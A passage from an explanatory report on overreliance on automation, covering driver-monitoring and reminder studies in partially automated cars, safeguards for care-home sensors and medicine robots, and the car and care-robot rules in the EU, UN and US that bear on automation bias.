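English inquests give some indication of who is responsible, although an inquest cannot attribute civil or criminal liability to a named person or organisation, as HM Coroner (2026) explained in an unrelated case. In the cases described above, the coroners addressed their concerns to institutions. Lake wrote to the care home's manager that a night-working policy was still unfinished three years after the death, and that staff could not hear the alarms everywhere in the building. Hayes wrote to the hospital trust, where nurses in charge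 had signed off inadequate observation sheets. Individual staff had also falsified records in both cases, and neither poor management nor an unreliable alarm excuses that.

Socialstyrelsen stresses that the same Swedish laws apply whether staff provide care in person or through technology, so the care provider must still follow up on how the care is working. In practice, some of this follow-up falls to relatives, who notice when the patient gets worse or the dispenser stops working. They may not realise that the municipality is depending on them.

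A family seeking compensation in England would usually claim against the care home, because employers are normally liable for their staff's negligence at work. A claim against the manufacturer is harder if the machine did what it was designed to do. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, but the claimant generally still has to show that a defect caused the harm. A bed sensor that detects nine falls in ten is not necessarily defective, though the manufacturer would have a weaker defence if it had advertised the sensor as a replacement for night rounds.

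If managers cut the night shift because they have bought sensors, they have already decided that the carer will rely on them. A carer looking after thirty residents alone should still be held responsible for deliberately ignoring an alert or recording a check that was never done. But the managers should be held responsible for a missed fall if they left the carer too little time to do the rounds.

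## Which designs and rules keep people attentive?

The people who design or buy a machine partly decide how much others will rely on it, so designers, managers and regulators can also make overreliance less likely. In cars, they mostly try to do this by monitoring the driver. Monitoring seems to keep most drivers' eyes on the road but does not ensure they act when the car makes a mistake.

### Monitoring and warnings

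Cars can only infer a driver's attention from signs such as hand contact and gaze. Many measure the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel, but this can miss a hand that rests still and doesn't show where the driver is looking. Some wheels sense touch instead. Cameras facing the driver estimate the direction of the head and eyes, though dark glasses can interfere.

If a driver seems inattentive for too long, the car usually shows a message or a light, then adds sounds or vibration. A gentle start avoids startling people, and a sound can reach a driver who isn't looking at the display. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down or stop. Some also lock the driver out of the automation for a set time or for the rest of the trip.

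Victor and others tested reminders on a test track in 2018. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, until the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, so a camera would have classed them as attentive. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, but they apparently still expected the car to avoid the object.

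Many cars on the road have weaker safeguards than the ones in that experiment. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rates 14 systems from the 2021 to 2024 model years. One was acceptable overall, two were marginal and 11 were poor. For driver monitoring alone, none was good, two were acceptable, four were marginal and eight were poor. A good overall rating requires a car to monitor both gaze and hands, and to slow to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. Some of these results are out of date because carmakers have since changed their software. The ratings are also based on design, not crash records. Ford's BlueCruise was one of the two systems with acceptable monitoring, and drivers using it have still hit stationary vehicles.

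### What drivers learn from reminders

Reminders may also teach drivers something their designers did not intend. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024; journal version 2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot system measured turning force on the wheel and did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers.

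The first stage of a reminder was a silent alert on the display. Later stages added tones, and the last slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders.

| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
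| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before a reminder escalated. The typical first-stage reminder lasted 3.45 seconds in the first week and 3.08 seconds in the fourth. But in both weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put them back. Once a reminder ended, they let go again about a second sooner than at the start.

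Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant. In video recorded around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving and time spent looking down or over the shoulder each rose by nine points. But glances at the car's display fell by eight points, so drivers probably watched the road almost as much as before. The total time people spent looking away also held steady in the Munich simulator.

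The study had no group without reminders, so some of the change may come from getting used to a new car. The researchers analysed only the periods around reminders, so the results don't show how attentive people were on the rest of the trip. Lockouts became rarer, which suggests they deter misuse, but one person accounted for 12 of the 16.

The driver already had a hand on the wheel when about half of the first-stage reminders began. People who get a warning while doing roughly what the car requires may learn to satisfy the sensor instead of watching the road. IIHS president David Harkey similarly argued, about the institute's Volvo trial, that drivers learn whatever the car counts as paying attention. A camera should do better because looking at the road is closer to what the driver needs to do, though it would not have helped the drivers who looked at the object and hit it.

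### Letting the driver steer

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. With shared control, or cooperative steering, the driver can move the car within its lane while the automation stays on. In other cars, turning the wheel switches off the steering support. Designers may choose this to avoid confusion about who is steering, but it gives drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone.

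In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems shared the steering with the driver, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not. The owners watched videos of driving situations and said what they would do. The videos showed an empty motorway, passing a pickup and trailer that hugged the lane line, and passing the same pickup after it had swerved in and out of its lane.

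On the empty road, owners of cars with shared steering were about as likely as the other group to say they would drive with no hands on the wheel. They were 40% less likely to say they would do this when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when it had been swerving. They were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the scene, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

These percentages are relative differences, and the absolute differences were smaller. In the swerving scene, about 5% of owners with shared steering said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with about 10% of other owners.

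Each group included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not, so that difference alone can't easily explain the result. But people chose their cars, and those who like to steer may prefer a car that lets them. The survey also recorded intentions, which drivers may not act on. IIHS paid for the survey after making shared steering one of its rating criteria.

Most owners believed that their system shared the steering, whether or not it did, so any effect of shared steering does not depend on drivers understanding the design. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that people avoid steering because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again". That is plausible, and a road trial could test it by recording drivers' hands, eyes and responses to hazards in the same car with and without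 shared steering. On a straight motorway, though, drivers have little to do even with shared steering.

### Explaining the machine's limits

An explanation before the first drive can protect people's trust in the car, but it doesn't always make that trust match how reliable the car is. Two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019, tested how trust changes when automation fails. In the first, with 31 people, trust fell after the car malfunctioned and pulled over safely, then recovered as the car drove without further faults.

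The second experiment had 47 people in four groups. Two of the groups learned beforehand that reflections, for example from the side of a white lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they practised with a malfunction. The explanation did not reliably lower their trust at the start. When a malfunction came during the main drive, average trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67 out of 7 among people who had had the explanation, and from 5.60 to 5.13 among those who had not.

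The researchers found a reliable dip in trust after a fault in one group and none in the other, but did not test directly whether the two groups' dips differed. With only 11 and 12 people in these groups, much of the gap could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the explanation or the practice helped. The group whose trust held steadier may have been better calibrated, since people who expect an occasional fault have no reason to change their opinion when one occurs. But their trust could also have been too high, and the experiment measured trust only by questionnaire.

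A display can instead give information at the moment a driver needs it. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (2023), Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues had 40 people aged 39 to 65 use partial automation in a simulator over three weeks. Half had an ordinary display. For the others, a cloud on the instrument panel grew and turned from yellow to red as the car neared the limits of its ability, and a message gave the reason, such as a sharp bend. Sounds and vibrations in the steering wheel alerted them when the automation had stopped steering.

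People with the fuller display knew more about some of the car's limits. They scored 6.2 out of 10 on whether the system could handle every bend, compared with 4.3 in the other group. They scored 3.8 on whether it could always brake to match a slower vehicle, compared with 2.0, so their average answer to that question was still on the wrong side of the scale after three weeks of warnings.

Their driving improved only in fog, where they kept closer to the middle of the lane after the automation stopped steering (about 0.3 metres away, compared with 0.43). It did not improve on bends, in traffic jams or where the road markings had disappeared. They rated their workload higher, and they looked at the instrument panel more before bends and missing markings, which took their eyes off the road just before they had to steer. Their trust also rose more, typically by one point out of ten. Monsaingeon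 and colleagues had hoped for this, but it is an improvement only if trust was too low before.

An earlier simulator study of 59 drivers, by Helldin and others, had a more encouraging result. Drivers who could see how uncertain the car was trusted it less and took over faster when necessary, even though they looked away from the road more. They seem to have saved their attention for when it was needed. That is sensible if the display always warns them when the car is in trouble, but it can't warn of errors the car doesn't detect. In the Munich simulator and the Mountain View crash, the car gave no sign that anything was wrong.

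Advice given once seems to have even less effect. In the 2026 Japanese test, people who had just heard about the car's limits trusted it about as much after driving as people who had heard only the basics. Drivers should still learn the limits, but these experiments give little reason to expect that this will keep them watching the road.

### What an agent should say about itself

Most in-car agents have no access to the driving software, and Hardin advises that they tell drivers so. An agent could answer a question about a sudden lane change with "I don't control the steering and can't see why it did that." The advice is reasonable, but nobody has tested whether following it changes how closely drivers watch the road. A related idea, giving each system its own voice, was tested and brought no measurable benefit.

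The evidence on how to express doubt is better, though it comes from text on a screen. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and others asked 404 people to answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Saying "I" is a human-like cue, so human-like cues may sometimes reduce overreliance. Some people still accepted wrong answers, and the participants had time to think, which a driver may not have.

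Too many messages could also be a problem. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two rules for when an agent should speak. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, sat in the passenger seat of a simulated, fully self-driving car. Under one rule, a recorded voice announced each of six events as it happened. Under the other, the voice announced an emergency vehicle at once, delayed two messages by 20 seconds, and skipped the other three events, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car while the passenger was already watching the road.

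| Average rating (out of 7) | Announces every event | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| How appropriate the communication was | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| How much it interrupted | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The selective agent interrupted people less but was also less useful to them because it left out some events. People found the delayed messages about as useful as immediate ones. Some passengers had treated announcements as evidence that the car had noticed something, and they lost that evidence when the agent stayed silent.

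The two agents received nearly identical trust ratings overall, but people who already trusted automated cars tended to trust the selective agent more, while sceptics tended to trust the talkative one more (a correlation of 0.72 between earlier trust and the difference in ratings). A single rule may therefore suit neither group, and the people who prefer a quieter agent may be those most at risk of overtrust.

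These were passengers with no duty to supervise, so the results do not show what would keep a Level 2 driver attentive. If the agent mentions every hazard it detects, such a driver may begin to take its silence as a sign that the road is clear. An agent that says little about ordinary traffic gives the driver less reason to depend on it, but designers would have to test this with people supervising a car.

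### Should looks match ability?

Designers often hear that a machine should look no more capable than it is. The theory of disappointed expectations supports this advice, and people would also be less likely to attribute a mind to a plain box. But the evidence that a machine's appearance affects how much people rely on it is weak, so a modest appearance can't replace a safeguard.

Matching can also mean fitting a robot's manner to its job. In 2003 experiments by Goetz, Kiesler and Powers, people complied more with a robot whose manner suited the task, such as a serious robot that led exercises. Compliance helps when the robot's instructions are right, but if a medicine robot has the wrong list, a serious manner might make people more likely to take the wrong tablet. Designers would do better to match a machine's appearance to its reliability than to the importance of its job, though this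 is an untested judgment.

### Safeguards in care

The most direct safeguard in care is a scheduled check by a person. In the earlier example of the bed sensors, residents spent the least time on the floor when the home kept its hourly rounds alongside the sensors. The check only works if it does not depend on the machine. A carer who reads "asleep" on a screen and copies it into the log has not made an independent check, and a home that assesses its rounds from the log won't find out.

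Staff often don't carry out rounds as scheduled. Harris and others evaluated regular nursing rounds in English hospitals and concluded in 2019 that there was very weak evidence that the rounds, as hospitals carried them out, were effective. Those rounds were for patients' general needs rather than for catching a machine's errors, but they show that a manager can't assume a check is useful just because it is scheduled. Staff need enough time to make the check and a clear idea of what they are checking for.

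Robots could guide some of these checks by showing what is unconfirmed. A dispenser that records a dose as "taken" when somebody has only removed the bag encourages overreliance. "Bag removed, not known whether dose taken" is accurate and shows the carer what to check. A screen could also show when somebody last updated the prescription.

Such reports are useful only if there are few enough for staff to act on. In a home that gives out 90 doses a day, a robot that flagged every dose it had not seen someone swallow might flag all 90, and staff would soon ignore the flags. If it flagged only the five that differed from a resident's usual pattern, a carer could follow up all five in person in less than half an hour. Staff would still need to check the other doses occasionally, because the robot would miss a resident whose usual pattern is to hide tablets.

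Training can show staff a machine failing. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, this led people to check more thoroughly. Faults are harder to spot when they are rare. In a 2005 laboratory search task by Wolfe and others, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by adding fake weapons to some X-ray images of luggage. A care home could switch off a sensor during a supervised drill and see whether anybody noticed.

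There is no good evidence yet on whether such drills would reduce harm in care homes. They cost little and are unlikely to cause harm, as long as someone switches the sensor back on afterwards. They would not help a carer who skips rounds because the home is short-staffed.

### Rules for cars

The main international rule for partial automation is UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who stays responsible for driving. It took effect on 22 September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The European Union and many other places use it to approve cars, but the United States does not. Approved systems must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn with increasing urgency, and respond safely if the driver does not react.

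Regulators are considering a version that would allow these systems to do more. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists stronger driver monitoring and manoeuvres that the car starts itself outside motorways. At the working party that sent the draft for a vote in June 2026, Norway worried that more of these manoeuvres and more hands-off driving might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries have six months to object to an amendment, so the new version could not take effect before the end of 2026.

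Separate EU rules apply whether or not a car has automation. Every new car has had to warn drivers who seem drowsy since July 2024, and distracted drivers since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds. The rules make cameras far more common, but a warning can at most get the driver to look at the road again.

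Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates cars for buyers, goes further than the law. It gives higher grades for assisted driving to cars that keep the driver involved, including through shared steering, and limits the credit for strong assistance if the driver has little reason to stay engaged. This addresses Bainbridge's problem, since a car with more capable automation needs stronger safeguards to earn a top grade. Carmakers can ignore the grades, though a poor one may reduce their sales.

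The EU may soon have to apply its rules to a much more capable system. By October, the Netherlands and seven other countries had approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Approval across the EU needs a vote by member states, which could take place on 15 December, according to *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a road safety campaign group. France will vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

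In the United States, no federal rule specifically requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, though Tesla carried out its 2023 Autopilot recall voluntarily after the agency investigated. The agency's design guidance dates from 2016. Otherwise, carmakers decide how to monitor drivers, under some pressure from ratings such as those of IIHS. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. The videos suggest that the monitoring sometimes fails at its most basic task, though they do not show how common sleeping at the wheel is.

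### Rules for care robots

Care robots come under more general laws. The EU's AI Act, unusually, names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and can ignore a system's output or stop it. Whether a care robot is high-risk depends on what it does and which product laws apply to it. The duty does not yet apply to robots that fall under the rules for AI in products such as medical devices. It was originally due to start for these products in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

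Even when it does, awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it. A manufacturer might meet the requirement with a warning in the manual, but a better way would be a design that makes checking quick, for instance by showing the current prescription next to the robot's reminder. The Act also does little directly for cars, which mostly remain under their own approval rules.

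The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers many robots and requires manufacturers to reduce risks from both normal operation and foreseeable misuse. Overreliance could count as foreseeable misuse, because carers predictably stop checking a machine that works. However, the regulation does not specify how to prevent it.

ISO 13482, a voluntary international standard for personal care robots first published in 2014, requires manufacturers to control the risk from a robot's wrong decisions, but it is more specific about physical dangers such as collisions, trapped limbs and loss of balance. It does not cover robots sold as medical devices. A robot can meet the standard even if nobody in the home checks what it reports.

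### Do the rules cover names, voices and faces?

None of the car rules described here limits how human-like an assistant may be. They regulate warnings and what the driver must do, so a carmaker can add a face or an affectionate voice without having to show that drivers still watch the road as closely. Euro NCAP considers whether an assistance system's name and marketing could mislead buyers, which applies to a name like Autopilot but not to a dashboard character called Eva.

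The AI Act comes closer. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But hardly anyone mistakes a talking dashboard for a person, and a driver who knows it is a machine may still believe that it is watching the road. The Act also bans AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might apply to a robot that manipulated a resident with dementia, but probably not to one that was merely too reassuring.

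The Machinery Regulation mentions human-like behaviour and encourages it. Where relevant, machines that can change their own behaviour must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions and body movements. They must also communicate what they are about to do in a way people understand. A robot that looks towards the door before moving there may well be safer to stand beside. The regulation does not address whether the same expressions lead people to trust the robot with tasks it does badly.

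The clearest warning about human-like design is in BS 8611, a voluntary British standard on the ethical design of robots, which lists anthropomorphism as a hazard and advises designers to avoid it where it is unnecessary. Manufacturers judge for themselves whether a robot needs a face, and a company that sells companion robots will usually conclude that it does.
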